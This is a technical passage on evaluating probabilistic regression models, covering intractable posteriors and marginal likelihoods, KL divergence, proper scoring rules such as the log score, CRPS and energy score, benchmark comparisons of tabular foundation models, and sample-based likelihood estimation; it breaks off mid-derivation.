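# Evaluating probabilistic regression models when the true posterior and the marginal likelihood are out of reach

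## What is being evaluated, and why there is no answer to compare it with

Regression predicts a continuous quantity from other measurements, such as the price of a commodity from interest rates and exchange rates. Ordinary regression returns one number for each case. A probabilistic regression model returns a distribution over the values the quantity might take, and sometimes a distribution over curves relating input to output, or over the parameters that define such a curve. The spread of a distribution can matter as much as its centre, because a buyer can plan differently around a price forecast of 50, give or take 2, than around one of 50, give or take 20.

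A predicted distribution is harder to evaluate than a single predicted number, which can be compared directly with the outcome. Each case yields only one outcome, and nobody observes the distribution that produced it. Bayesian models add another difficulty because their assumptions and the data together determine one correct posterior distribution, which nobody can compute outside a few simple models. Researchers therefore test these models indirectly, using several checks that measure different things.

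### Five quantities and a small example

A Bayesian regression model starts from two choices. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability of the data D if the parameters have the value θ. The prior p(θ) is a distribution over θ chosen before anyone looks at the data. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over parameters after conditioning on the data:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

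The denominator is the marginal likelihood, also known as the evidence. It is the probability the model gives to the observed data after averaging over the prior, and it makes the posterior integrate to one:

p(D) = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

To predict a new outcome y′ at a new input x′, one averages the predictions of all parameter values, weighting each by its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

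p(y′ | x′, D) = ∫ p(y′ | x′, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Rasmussen and Williams work through these formulas for straight-line models in the chapter *Regression* of their textbook on Gaussian processes. With only a slope, their model is about the smallest example that has every piece. Let y = θx + noise, where the noise and the prior on the slope θ are both Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The only observation is y = 1 at x = 1.

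For Gaussians, precisions (one over the variance) add. The prior and the observation each contribute 1, so the posterior has precision 2 and variance 0.5. Its mean is halfway between the prior mean of 0 and the observed 1, so the posterior is N(0.5, 0.5). At x = 1, the variance of a new outcome is 0.5 from uncertainty about the slope plus 1 from noise, so the predictive distribution is N(0.5, 1.5). At x = 3 it is N(1.5, 5.5), because uncertainty about the slope adds more variance farther from x = 0.

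Before the observation, y at x = 1 is the sum of a N(0, 1) slope and N(0, 1) noise, so it follows N(0, 2). The marginal likelihood is the density of N(0, 2) at the observed value 1, which is 0.2197, and its logarithm is about −1.516. Bayes' rule can be checked at θ = 0.5, where the prior density and the likelihood are both 0.352. Their product is 0.124, and dividing by 0.2197 gives 0.564, the density of the posterior, N(0.5, 0.5), at its centre.

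### Why the constant is out of reach

Computing the product 0.124 took two evaluations and a multiplication, and the same calculation stays about that easy for much larger models. Farquhar (2022) notes in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* that one can generally write down both the prior and the likelihood for a neural network. One can then evaluate their product, the unnormalised posterior, at any chosen θ. The denominator is hard to compute because it requires averaging the likelihood over every θ.

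In the slope example that average has a formula because Gaussians combine into Gaussians. When the model's output is not linear in θ, as in a neural network, that formula no longer applies. Friel and Wyse (2011), in *Estimating the model evidence*, judge the integral analytically intractable for almost all statistical models, since it runs over many dimensions and the function inside it is usually complicated and highly variable. Cameron (2013), in *Recursive Pathways to Marginal Likelihood Estimation with Prior-Sensitivity Analysis*, limits numerical integration on a grid to roughly five to ten dimensions, and the integral has one dimension per parameter. A network with one input, one output and a single hidden layer of 50 units, tiny by current standards, has 151 parameters. A grid with only two values for each would have more than 10⁴⁵ points.

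One can estimate the marginal likelihood by drawing many θ from the prior and averaging their likelihoods. The error of this average does not, in principle, depend on the number of dimensions. But the prior is typically more diffuse than the likelihood, as *Machine learning assisted Bayesian model comparison* (2021) points out, so most draws land where the likelihood is close to zero and the estimate depends mostly on the few that do not.

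For some models, the marginal likelihood integral can't even be set up. *Evidence Networks* (2023) describes two obstacles besides the amount of computation the integral takes. The densities inside it may be unknown, or there may be no underlying set of parameters that generates the data. Densities are routinely unknown when the model is a simulator, a program that produces datasets without giving the probability of any of them.

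The normalising constant does not depend on θ, so the unnormalised posterior already has the right shape. But prediction needs an integral over that shape, and Farquhar notes that this integral is intractable too. The standard workaround is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through parameter space whose steps depend only on ratios of the unnormalised posterior, so the constant cancels. MCMC would draw from the exact posterior if it ran forever, but there is no certain sign that a finite run has gone on long enough. If the posterior has several separate peaks, the walk can take a very long time to cross between them. For a complicated model, researchers therefore usually use a longer and more careful approximation as ground truth.

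Even if the marginal likelihood were known, it would not settle which model is better, because it is very sensitive to the prior, as Friel and Wyse warn. In the slope example, widening the prior variance from 100 to 10,000 barely changes the posterior, from N(0.990, 0.990) to N(1.000, 1.000), but reduces the marginal likelihood to about a tenth of its former value. The marginal likelihood is still useful enough that people go to some trouble to estimate or bound it.

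Statisticians regard the reliable assessment of posterior approximations as an open problem. *Grand Challenges in Bayesian Computation* (Bhattacharya, Linero and Oates, 2024), which drew on a poll of specialists, lists it as one of three grand challenges and notes that even test problems with a high-quality ground truth are hard to find.

### Three things "quality" can mean

Saying how far an approximation is from the right answer requires a measure of distance between distributions, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

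KL(p ‖ q) = ∫ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)] dy

It is the average loss in log probability from using q when outcomes really come from p. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. For two Gaussians, N(m₁, v₁) and N(m₂, v₂), it has a closed form:

KL = ½ [v₁/v₂ − 1 + (m₁ − m₂)²/v₂ + log(v₂/v₁)]

The divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Suppose a method returns N(0.5, 0.25) for the slope, with half the variance of the exact posterior N(0.5, 0.5). The divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation is 0.153 nats, and the divergence in the other direction is 0.097 nats. The gap is small here, but when the posterior has several peaks, the first direction favours an approximation that spreads over all of them, while the second favours one that settles on a single peak.

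That leaves the question of what to measure the distance from, and there are three candidates.

One is the data-generating distribution, the real process behind the outcomes, whatever the model assumes. Suppose the real slope is 0.8 and the noise variance is 1. Then outcomes at x = 1 follow N(0.8, 1), and the exact predictive distribution N(0.5, 1.5) is 0.066 nats away in KL divergence. The inference is exact, so this gap exists only because there is a single observation. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, call the gap that remains when exact Bayesian inference is done on a finite dataset the context error. Averaged over slopes drawn from the prior, it is ½ log 1.5, or 0.203 nats, in the example, and would be 0.005 after a hundred observations at x = 1. If the model is misspecified, meaning that no parameter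 setting reproduces the real process, more data does not close the gap, because the posterior narrows onto the setting whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the real process.

Another candidate is the exact posterior predictive distribution, the prediction that the model's assumptions and the data imply. Suppose a sloppy method happens to return N(0.8, 1). This forecasts the real process perfectly, but it is wrong by 0.092 nats as Bayesian inference, because one observation at y = 1 doesn't justify so confident a prediction. That error matters to someone checking an inference algorithm, while someone buying commodities cares how close the forecast is to the real process. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, argue for treating the choice of model and the quality of inference as separate matters, since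 a poor approximation of the posterior can have a high test log-likelihood (the average log density that predictions give to held-out outcomes).

The last is the exact posterior over parameters. A method can predict correctly and still get this posterior wrong. Suppose a method reports the slope as N(0.5, 0.25), which is too narrow, and compensates by inflating the noise variance to 1.25. Its prediction at x = 1 is N(0.5, 1.5), which is exact, but at x = 2 it gives N(1, 2.25) when the exact answer is N(1, 3). A test at x = 1 alone would not reveal the error. Neural networks leave much more room for a wrong posterior to give correct predictions. Farquhar proved that a wide enough fully connected network with at least two hidden layers can match any predictive distribution as closely as one likes while treating all its weights as independent, even where the weights in the true posterior are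 correlated. This is useful for forecasting, but a scientist who wants to know the slope still needs a correct posterior.

Researchers disagree about whether closeness to an exact Bayesian answer is worth pursuing at all. Farquhar thinks it is not, at least as a general yardstick. He lists several plausible distances, which can be measured between parameters, functions or predictions, and observes that the best approximation under one will not be the best under another, so no single ranking of methods exists. He proposes instead to fix a decision problem and a data distribution and ask which approximation gives the highest expected utility. This seems right for a forecaster, but it makes the evaluation depend mostly on the data-generating distribution, and it gives less help to someone who wants to know whether inference software computes what it is supposed to.

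### The models under evaluation

The available checks depend on what a model provides. Scoring a held-out outcome by its log probability requires a predictive density. Other tests compare the truth with random draws of parameters or whole functions. Testing on simulated data with known answers requires at least the ability to sample from the prior, and several diagnostics need the unnormalised posterior. Four families of model differ considerably in which of these they provide.

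A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel k(x, x′) fixes how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. The slope example is one, with k(x, x′) = xx′. Given n observations y with noise variance σ², the predictive distribution at x′ is Gaussian with

mean = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y and variance = k(x′, x′) + σ² − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

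where K holds the kernel values among the observed inputs and k those between them and x′. Putting in the single observation gives back 0.5 and 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. Everything is available here: an explicit prior, the predictive density, the marginal likelihood and joint samples of the function at as many inputs as one likes. That is why Gaussian processes serve so often as the known answer for testing other methods. The cost is the matrix inverse, whose work grows as n³, as Young (2026), in *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes*, recounts. Sparse approximations summarise the data through M well-placed inducing points and bring the cost down to the order of M²n. With 10,000 observations and 100 inducing points, that is about 10⁸ operations instead of 10¹². Exactness also goes, without any sparse approximation, as soon as the kernel's own settings have a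 prior.

A Bayesian neural network puts a prior on the weights W of a neural network and models outcomes as y = f(x; W) + noise. The prior density and likelihood are explicit, so the unnormalised posterior can be computed at any W. The normalised posterior cannot, and every inference method for these networks is approximate. Variational inference picks the member of a simple family of distributions that is closest to the posterior, usually measured by the KL divergence from the approximation to the posterior. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the posterior's highest point, and MCMC collects draws of the weights. All three methods yield sampled weights, and each sample defines a function. The predictive density is estimated by averaging over these samples, which adds sampling error.

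People can write down an explicit prior, such as a Gaussian over a neural network's weights, without knowing much about which functions it favours. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, call it "fiendishly difficult" to choose weight priors that lead to sensible predictions.

The remaining two families use amortised inference. Their developers train one network on many datasets, and the network then maps a new dataset to a predictive distribution in a single pass, without solving a new inference problem.

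In a latent neural process, one network turns each observed pair (x, y) into a vector and averages the vectors. A second network maps the average to a Gaussian over a hidden variable z, and a third, the decoder, turns z and a new input into a prediction. Each draw of z gives one function, so functions are easy to sample. Computing the density requires integrating over z, and the integral has no formula for the usual nonlinear decoders. Young's analysis assumes a decoder that is linear in z, which makes the integral Gaussian. The model has no explicit prior to evaluate or sample. Rochussen and Fortuin explain that any prior is implicit in the training datasets. If those datasets come from the real world, there is no exact posterior predictive to compare against, even in principle, unless someone first writes down the process that generated them. Young gets a definite target by drawing the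 training functions from a Gaussian process. In some variants, the prediction at one input changes with the other inputs in the same query, so the predictions do not come from any single distribution over functions.

Prior-data fitted networks are transformers, the architecture behind large language models, trained entirely on simulated data. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the training procedure, which draws a task from the prior, generates a dataset from it, hides some of the outcomes, and adjusts the network to lower the average of −log q(y | x, D), where q is the network's prediction for a hidden outcome y given its inputs x and the remaining data D. This procedure needs only the ability to sample datasets, whereas MCMC needs an unnormalised posterior and variational inference needs densities. The prior can therefore be any program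 that generates datasets, so in general nobody can evaluate its density.

Müller and colleagues showed that the training loss equals the expected KL divergence from the exact predictive distribution to the network's output, plus a constant, which is the loss the exact distribution would incur. For a network trained on the slope example, with one observation and one query at x = 1, this constant is 1.622 nats, so a loss of 1.65 would mean an average error of about 0.03 nats. The constant is unknown for the elaborate priors behind current models of tabular data, so a loss of 1.65 there could be excellent or poor. Hülskamp and colleagues call the difference between the loss and this constant the amortisation error. They distinguish it from the context error and from the prior error, which arises when real tasks differ from the simulated ones.

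Most of these networks output a histogram, which assigns a probability to each of many bins and so gives a density that is constant within each bin. According to *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026), the best such a network can do is output the exact predictive distribution averaged within each bin and cut off at the ends. The remaining error shrinks as the widest bin gets narrower, except for the part due to the small probability beyond the cut-offs.

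The format of the predicted distribution varies between models, which affects scoring. TabPFN, a widely used network for tabular data, predicts bin probabilities, while its rival TabICL predicts quantiles, as *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes. Quantiles are not a density, so to compare the two models, *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (2026) interpolated TabICL's quantiles into a cumulative distribution and differentiated it numerically. It also had to smooth and rescale TabPFN's histograms. The log score of either model therefore depends partly on the conversion.

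Neither format supplies samples of functions. The networks process each query separately, so they give a distribution for the outcome at each input but no information about how outcomes at different inputs vary together. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) encounters this limit when estimating the average effect of a treatment, which requires posterior draws of entire functions.

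They also don't usually return a posterior over parameters, though the training method allows it. *Fitting Bayesian stable isotope mixing models in under a second* (2026) describes networks for a model whose parameters include the proportions of different foods in an animal's diet. Each training pair consists of a simulated dataset and the parameters that produced it, and the networks output a 1,000-bin histogram for each parameter. The relevant target is then the exact posterior for each parameter separately, because separate histograms don't show how the parameters depend on one another.

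## Scoring predictions on held-out data

A held-out case is an input and its outcome that were not used to train the model. The model predicts a distribution p for the outcome, and a scoring rule S(p, y) assigns a number to that prediction given the observed outcome y. The tester averages this number over many held-out cases. By the usual convention, a lower average is better.

Some plausible scoring rules reward forecasters for misreporting what they believe. One is minus the forecast density at the outcome y, where lower is better. Suppose outcomes follow N(0, 1), and a forecaster who knows this reports N(0, v). The density at the outcome averages 1/√(2π(1 + v)). This is 0.282 for the true variance, v = 1, and rises towards 0.399 as v shrinks to zero, so the forecaster improves the average score by understating the variance.

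A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can never gain by such tricks. When outcomes come from q, reporting q must give an expected score at least as good as reporting anything else:

E[S(q, y)] ≤ E[S(p, y)] for every p, with y drawn from q

The rule is strictly proper if only q reaches the minimum. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier's 1950 score for yes-or-no events, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). They credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general condition. Strictness matters in regression because the squared error of the predicted mean is proper but not strictly proper. For example, N(0, 1) and N(0, 4) always get the same score because they have the same mean.

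### Why the log score needs no ground truth

The log score is −log p(y). To see that it is strictly proper, add and subtract log q(y):

−log p(y) = −log q(y) + log [q(y) / p(y)]

Averaging over outcomes drawn from q gives

E[−log p(y)] = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

where H(q) is the entropy of the true distribution, meaning the log score that q itself would get on average. The KL divergence is never negative, because log t ≤ t − 1. With t = p/q, this gives −KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q log(p/q) ≤ ∫ (p − q) ≤ 0, with equality only where p = q.

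The entropy doesn't depend on the forecast, so it cancels when two forecasters are scored on the same outcomes. The expected difference between their log scores therefore equals the difference between their KL divergences from the truth, and a tester can rank them without knowing q. In the slope example from the previous section, outcomes at x = 1 followed N(0.8, 1), which has entropy 1.419. The exact Bayesian prediction N(0.5, 1.5) has an expected log score of 1.485, and the lucky guess N(0.8, 1) has 1.419. Given enough outcomes, a tester would find this gap of 0.066 nats without knowing that the true mean is 0.8.

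The entropy is a constant that is usually unknown, like the constant in the training loss of prior-data fitted networks, so the score alone does not show how much a forecaster could still improve. The score also depends on the unit of measurement. Recording prices in cents instead of dollars adds log 100, or 4.6, to every forecaster's log score but does not change the differences between forecasters.

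The log score requires a density at the observed outcome. For models with hidden variables, such as latent neural processes, that density is an intractable integral, so testers must use a bound or an estimate. A forecast that assigns zero density to an outcome that occurs gets an infinite log score, which good forecasts on other outcomes cannot offset.

### The CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares cumulative distributions instead of densities. Let F(t) be the predicted probability that the outcome is at most t. Once the outcome y is known, the right answer is 0 for every t below y and 1 from y upwards, and the CRPS integrates the squared gap:

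CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt

The CRPS integrates the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most t" over all thresholds t. Like the expected log score, the expected CRPS splits into a term that depends only on the truth and a term that depends on the prediction's error. For the CRPS, the second term is ∫ (F − F_q)² dt, where F is the predicted cumulative distribution and F_q is the true one. The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

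An equivalent form uses random draws. If X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, then

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. A forecast with all its probability at one point has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error. The score is in the units of the outcome and doesn't require a density. For a Gaussian N(μ, σ²), with z = (y − μ)/σ, φ the standard Gaussian density and Φ its cumulative distribution,

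CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

Many models return only a set of m draws x₁, …, xₘ. The obvious estimate replaces both expectations by averages, and it is biased, because the m² pairs in the second average include m pairs of a draw with itself, all at distance zero. The remedy is to average over the m(m − 1) pairs of different draws:

(1/m) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − [1 / (2m(m − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} |xᵢ − xⱼ|

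For m draws from N(0, 1), the uncorrected score is too high by 0.564/m on average. With ten draws that is 0.056, about a quarter of the 0.234 that N(0, 1) gets when y = 0. The bias also favours overconfident models. If outcomes follow N(0, 1) and every forecast consists of ten draws, the uncorrected score is lowest on average for draws with a standard deviation of about 0.83. *STIPP* (Landry, Gouttevin and colleagues, 2026) uses the corrected version, which meteorologists call the "fair" score, to train a model that forecasts weather at stations in the French Alps.

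### How much the tails count

All strictly proper scores rank the true distribution first, but they often rank two wrong forecasts differently. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that this happens even with infinite data. The table scores the forecasts N(0, 1) and N(0, 4), where the second parameter is the variance, at y = 0 and y = 6. It adds a third rule, the interval score, which for a central 90% interval is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome misses the interval.

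| Score | N(0, 1) at y = 0 | N(0, 4) at y = 0 | N(0, 1) at y = 6 | N(0, 4) at y = 6 | Share of sixes above which N(0, 4) wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.92 | 1.61 | 18.92 | 6.11 | 5% |
| 90% interval score | 3.29 | 6.58 | 90.39 | 60.79 | 10% |
| CRPS | 0.23 | 0.47 | 5.44 | 4.87 | 29% |

All three scores favour the narrow forecast at 0 and the wide one at 6, but by very different margins. If one outcome in five is a 6 and the rest are 0, the wide forecast has the better average log score (2.51 against 4.52), but the narrow one has the better average CRPS (1.27 against 1.35).

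The log score of a Gaussian forecast grows with the square of the outcome's distance from the mean, measured in predicted standard deviations, so the wide forecast's advantage at a far outcome has no upper limit. The CRPS of a Gaussian at a far outcome is close to |y − μ| − σ/√π. Both forecasts are centred 6 units from the outcome, so the distance term is the same for both and makes up most of each score. The wide forecast's advantage cannot exceed 1/√π, or 0.564, however extreme the outcome.

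The choice between the log score and the CRPS depends on the purpose. The gap in log score matters to someone who needs to know whether a 6 is a one-in-a-billion or a one-in-a-thousand event. But a single typing error that turns 6 into 60 gives the narrow forecast a penalty of 1,800 nats, which can decide a whole comparison, whereas the forecasts' CRPS values would barely differ. Some versions of the CRPS put extra weight on chosen quantiles, for users who care more about one tail.

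No proper score can verify that a forecast's far tail is correct. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a 2019 proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that, under weak conditions, for any distribution there is another with a different kind of tail and an arbitrarily close expected score. For example, a correct forecast of N(0, 1) loses at most about a millionth of a nat in log score if it is mixed with one part in a million of a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean.

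### Several outcomes together

A buyer who needs a commodity on two days cares about the total cost. Separate forecasts of the two prices are not enough to predict it, because its distribution also depends on how the prices vary together. Suppose the two prices, suitably scaled, are standard normal with correlation 0.9. Their sum has variance 3.8. A buyer who treats them as independent will expect a variance of 2 and set aside too little money for a high total.

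The log score extends directly to a joint prediction, as −log p(y₁, …, y_τ) for τ outcomes. In the two-day example the forecast of independence has exactly the right distribution for each day, so a test of one day at a time would find nothing wrong. Its joint loss relative to the truth is

KL = −½ log(1 − 0.9²) = 0.83 nats

All of this loss comes from the second day. Once the first price y₁ is known, the second follows N(0.9y₁, 0.19), but the independent forecast is still N(0, 1).

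In regression, the dependence between outcomes often comes from uncertainty about the function. In the slope example, the outcomes at x = 1 and x = 3 have a correlation of 0.52 in the exact predictive distribution, because the same unknown slope affects both. Multiplying the two separate predictions lowers the expected joint log score by 0.16 nats. Prior-data fitted networks process each query separately, so they can do no better than multiplying their predictions.

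*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) gives an example with two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other is equally likely to land heads every time or tails every time. Both have a 50% chance of heads on the next flip. Over two flips, the fair coin gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 0.25, while the other gives two heads and two tails a probability of 0.5 each. A gambler who wants many heads should flip the second coin once, then keep flipping it if it lands heads or switch to the fair coin if it lands tails. Forecasts of single flips can't suggest this plan because they are the same for both coins.

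The testbed was an early attempt to measure this for neural networks. It uses classification because the likelihoods are simple. A random network with two hidden layers of 50 units assigns label probabilities to points in the plane. Each method trains on between 1 and 1,000 labelled points and then predicts either one new label or ten at once. The testers sampled the network, so they know the true probabilities and can estimate the KL divergence from them to each prediction. Even exact Bayesian inference would have a loss above zero, because the comparison is with the data-generating distribution.

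After tuning, all seven methods had losses between 0.122 and 0.130 on single predictions. None clearly beat a plain network except a form of MCMC adapted to neural networks, whose lead was small. On ten labels at once the plain network lost 1.367 nats. Deep ensembles (several networks trained separately), dropout (randomly switching off units) and a variational method called Bayes by backprop did about the same, at 1.347 to 1.375. Three others did much better:

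- hypermodels, in which one network generates the weights of another, at 1.107;
- ensembles whose members each include a fixed random function to represent prior uncertainty, at 1.015;
- MCMC, at 0.947.

The ten labels are independent given the true network, so a forecast that multiplies its single-label predictions together should have ten times its single-label loss, which comes to about 1.29 for the plain network. The popular methods all had losses near or above 1.29, which suggests that they captured almost none of the dependence among labels that arises when the network is unknown.

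To see whether this affects decisions, Osband and colleagues had the methods choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions with unknown rewards, each action a point in 50 dimensions instead of two. They left out MCMC because it was too slow. Total regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best action, correlated strongly with the joint loss but not significantly with the single-prediction loss. The result held when they changed the activation function or width of the random networks. The setting was favorable, though, because the methods' architecture resembled the generator's and the tuning target already included the joint loss.

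*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proves that a model can have a small expected loss on single predictions and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, whereas a small expected joint loss guarantees near-optimal decisions. In its experiments, adding a small network to a large image classifier hardly changes the single predictions but makes the joint predictions better than those of an ensemble of 100 networks. Randomly chosen inputs in high dimensions have little to do with one another, so a joint test needs either very large sets of inputs or sets that repeat a few of them.

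### Energy and variogram scores

Joint densities are often unavailable even when joint draws are easy to produce. The energy score applies the sample form of the CRPS to vectors, with the Euclidean distance in place of the absolute value:

ES(p, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

The energy score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean distance, and the same correction for a finite number of draws applies. A more general version raises each distance to a power β between 0 and 2.

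Strict propriety guarantees that a forecast with the wrong dependence gets a worse expected score, but it doesn't determine how much worse. In the two-day example, the true distribution has an expected energy score of 0.827, and a forecast that assumes independence has 0.863. A forecast with the right correlation but both means wrong by 0.3 standard deviations is worse than the true distribution by the same 0.036. In expected log score, the forecast with the wrong means is worse by only 0.05 nats, while the forecast that ignores the correlation is worse by 0.83.

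The energy score is so insensitive to correlation because it is based on distances. The expected squared distance between a forecast draw and the outcome depends on the mean and variance of each coordinate but not on their correlation. Using the plain distance instead makes the score depend slightly on correlation, but this dependence disappears as the exponent β approaches 2. Landry and colleagues doubt that the energy score could detect all the relevant structure in a full weather forecast, which has an enormous number of dimensions and few draws. They compute it for one variable at one station at a time, over the hourly values of a 42-hour forecast.

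According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Scheuerer and Hamill proposed the variogram score in 2015 to deal with this weakness. It looks at differences between pairs of outcomes:

VS(p, y) = Σ wᵢⱼ ( |yᵢ − yⱼ|^r − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^r )²

with weights wᵢⱼ and a power r that the user chooses. Strongly correlated outcomes stay close together, so the forecast of independence predicts differences that are much too large. With r = 1 and the single pair counted once, its expected variogram score is 0.668, compared with 0.073 for the truth.

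The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. It depends only on differences between values, so adding 100 to every predicted value leaves it unchanged. It therefore needs to be paired with a score that evaluates each outcome separately, such as the CRPS. Where a joint density exists, the joint log score evaluates both the individual outcomes and their dependence, but it is sensitive to outliers.

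### Standard errors and paired comparison

An average score is an estimate, and its uncertainty is often larger than the differences people report. Suppose outcomes follow N(0, 1), and the competing forecasts are N(0, 1) and N(0.1, 1). The true gap in expected log score is 0.005 nats, but each forecast's score varies from case to case with a standard deviation of about 0.71, mostly because some outcomes lie far from 0 and score poorly under both forecasts.

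The tester can remove that shared variation by taking the difference in scores for each case, dᵢ = S(pᵢ, yᵢ) − S(p′ᵢ, yᵢ). The mean of the dᵢ estimates the gap, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. Here that standard deviation is 0.1, so the gap reaches two standard errors after 1,600 cases. If the tester had scored the forecasts on separate sets of outcomes, or compared two published averages using their separate error bars, they would have needed about 160,000 cases in each set.

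The usual standard error assumes independent cases, so it is too small for forecasts of consecutive days, which tend to go wrong together. Economists have developed tests for comparing forecasts over time, starting with the one by Diebold and Mariano. Outliers can also make a comparison unreliable. With the two forecasts in the table above and 100 outcomes, five of them equal to 6, the mean difference in log score is 0.02 with a standard error of about 0.3, and one more or one fewer 6 would determine which forecast scores better.

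The independent unit for comparing methods is the dataset. A million test points from one dataset can show precisely that one fitted model beats another on that dataset, but they provide little evidence about whether the same method would win on another dataset.

### Tabular foundation models under several scores

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL predict whole distributions, but benchmarks have mostly compared them by the error of a single predicted number. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) applies several scoring rules instead. Its results of 8 September 2026 cover 51 models, many of them variants of one another, on 101 regression datasets from areas such as finance, physics, engineering and environmental science. It uses five-fold cross-validation on each dataset, with at most 2,400 training and 600 test cases per fold. This cap may slightly favour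 the foundation models, since boosted trees gain more from larger tables.

Scores in different units can't sensibly be averaged across datasets, so the benchmark ranks the 51 models within each dataset and averages the ranks. The table below shows a selection. RMSE, the root mean squared error, measures only the accuracy of the predicted mean.

| Model | Mean rank, CRPS | Mean rank, 90% interval score | Mean rank, RMSE |
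|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Tabular | 8.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| TabPFN v3 | 8.7 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| TabPFN v2.5, fine-tuned on a logarithmic relative of the CRPS | 11.1 | 10.7 | 12.6 |
| TabICL v2 | 14.1 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| TabPFN v2.6 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 18.1 |
| CatBoost, predicting quantiles | 36.6 | 40.9 | 33.7 |
| NGBoost, predicting a Gaussian | 39.8 | 36.7 | 37.9 |

The same three models lead on CRPS, RMSE and the interval score, and the foundation models are far ahead of the boosted trees in the last two rows. Below the top three, the order depends on the measure. TabPFN v2.6 does noticeably better on RMSE, which scores only the mean, and CatBoost beats NGBoost on CRPS and RMSE but trails it on the interval score.

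Landsgesell and colleagues conclude that rankings depend on the scoring rule. The measured rankings do change with the rule, but many of the changes are within the noise. They average over folds first, because scores from folds of the same dataset are not independent, and then use the Nemenyi test. Under this test, two models differ significantly only if their mean ranks are further apart than a threshold, which grows with the number of models compared. For 51 models and 101 datasets, the threshold is roughly 8 ranks. CatBoost and NGBoost are never more than about 4 ranks apart, so the test can't separate them under any of the three measures. EXAONE Tabular and TabICL v2 are also too close for it to separate. A paired comparison of just two models would be more sensitive, because the Nemenyi threshold is high partly to account for every possible pair among the 51.

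The overall results don't depend much on the ranking method. Standardising the scores within each dataset, which preserves the size of the differences, gives rankings that correlate with the rank-based ones at about 0.97 on average. Rankings also stay similar when the cap on dataset size rises from 1,000 to 8,000 cases.

*Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), a companion study, isolates the effect of the scoring rule by comparing five invented forecasts of a noise-free function, sin(x) for x between −3 and 3. Each forecast gives a single number at each x. One is too high by 0.1 everywhere. Another is perfect except between −0.2 and 0.2, where it is too high by 2. For single-number forecasts, the energy score with power β is the average of the absolute error raised to the power β. The forecast with the rare large error wins when β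 is below about 0.9, and the one with the constant small error wins above that. At β = 2, which is squared error, the forecast with the rare large error falls to fourth place.

When the same study fine-tuned a version of TabPFN on many different scores, training on a score often did not give the best result on it. The model trained with β = 0.5 was among the best for every β in the evaluation, while models trained with larger values were not reliably the best at their own β. Similarly, in ScoringBench, the version fine-tuned on the 90% interval score has a mean rank of 15.5 on that score, well behind the 10.7 of the version fine-tuned on the logarithmic relative of the CRPS. The cause may be the length of training, the capacity of the model or the training settings, which the experiments did not separate. A model's result on a score, good or bad, therefore does not show whether its developers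 trained it for that score.

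## Estimating a likelihood that cannot be computed

The log score needs the density that a model gives to the outcome that occurred, and a latent neural process has no formula for it. Given observed data D, the density of new outcomes y at inputs X is an average over every value of the hidden variable z:

p(y | X, D) = ∫ p(y | X, z) p(z | D) dz

The marginal likelihood is the same kind of integral, with the parameters θ in place of z and the prior in place of p(z | D). An estimator for one therefore works for the other, and we can check its accuracy on the slope example, where the true answer is known.

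### Averaging over samples

The simplest estimator draws L values of z from p(z | D), averages the densities they give to the outcomes, and takes the logarithm:

log [ (1/L) Σₗ p(y | X, zₗ) ]

With several outcomes, the tester multiplies their densities for each zₗ and then averages the products, because averaging each outcome's density separately would discard the dependence between outcomes.

The average inside the brackets is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is exactly the density being estimated. The logarithm curves downwards, so an underestimate of the density lowers it more than an equally large overestimate raises it. By Jensen's inequality, E[log Ẑ] ≤ log E[Ẑ] for any positive estimate Ẑ, so the estimated log density is too low on average and makes the model's log score look worse than it is. Researchers call the estimate a lower bound, although a single run can exceed the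 true log density.

In the slope example, one draw of θ from the prior N(0, 1) gives the observation y = 1 a log density of −0.919 − ½(1 − θ)². The expected value of (1 − θ)² is 2, so the estimate averages −1.919, while the true log marginal likelihood is −1.516. The gap of 0.403 is the KL divergence from the prior to the posterior. To see why, write Bayes' rule as

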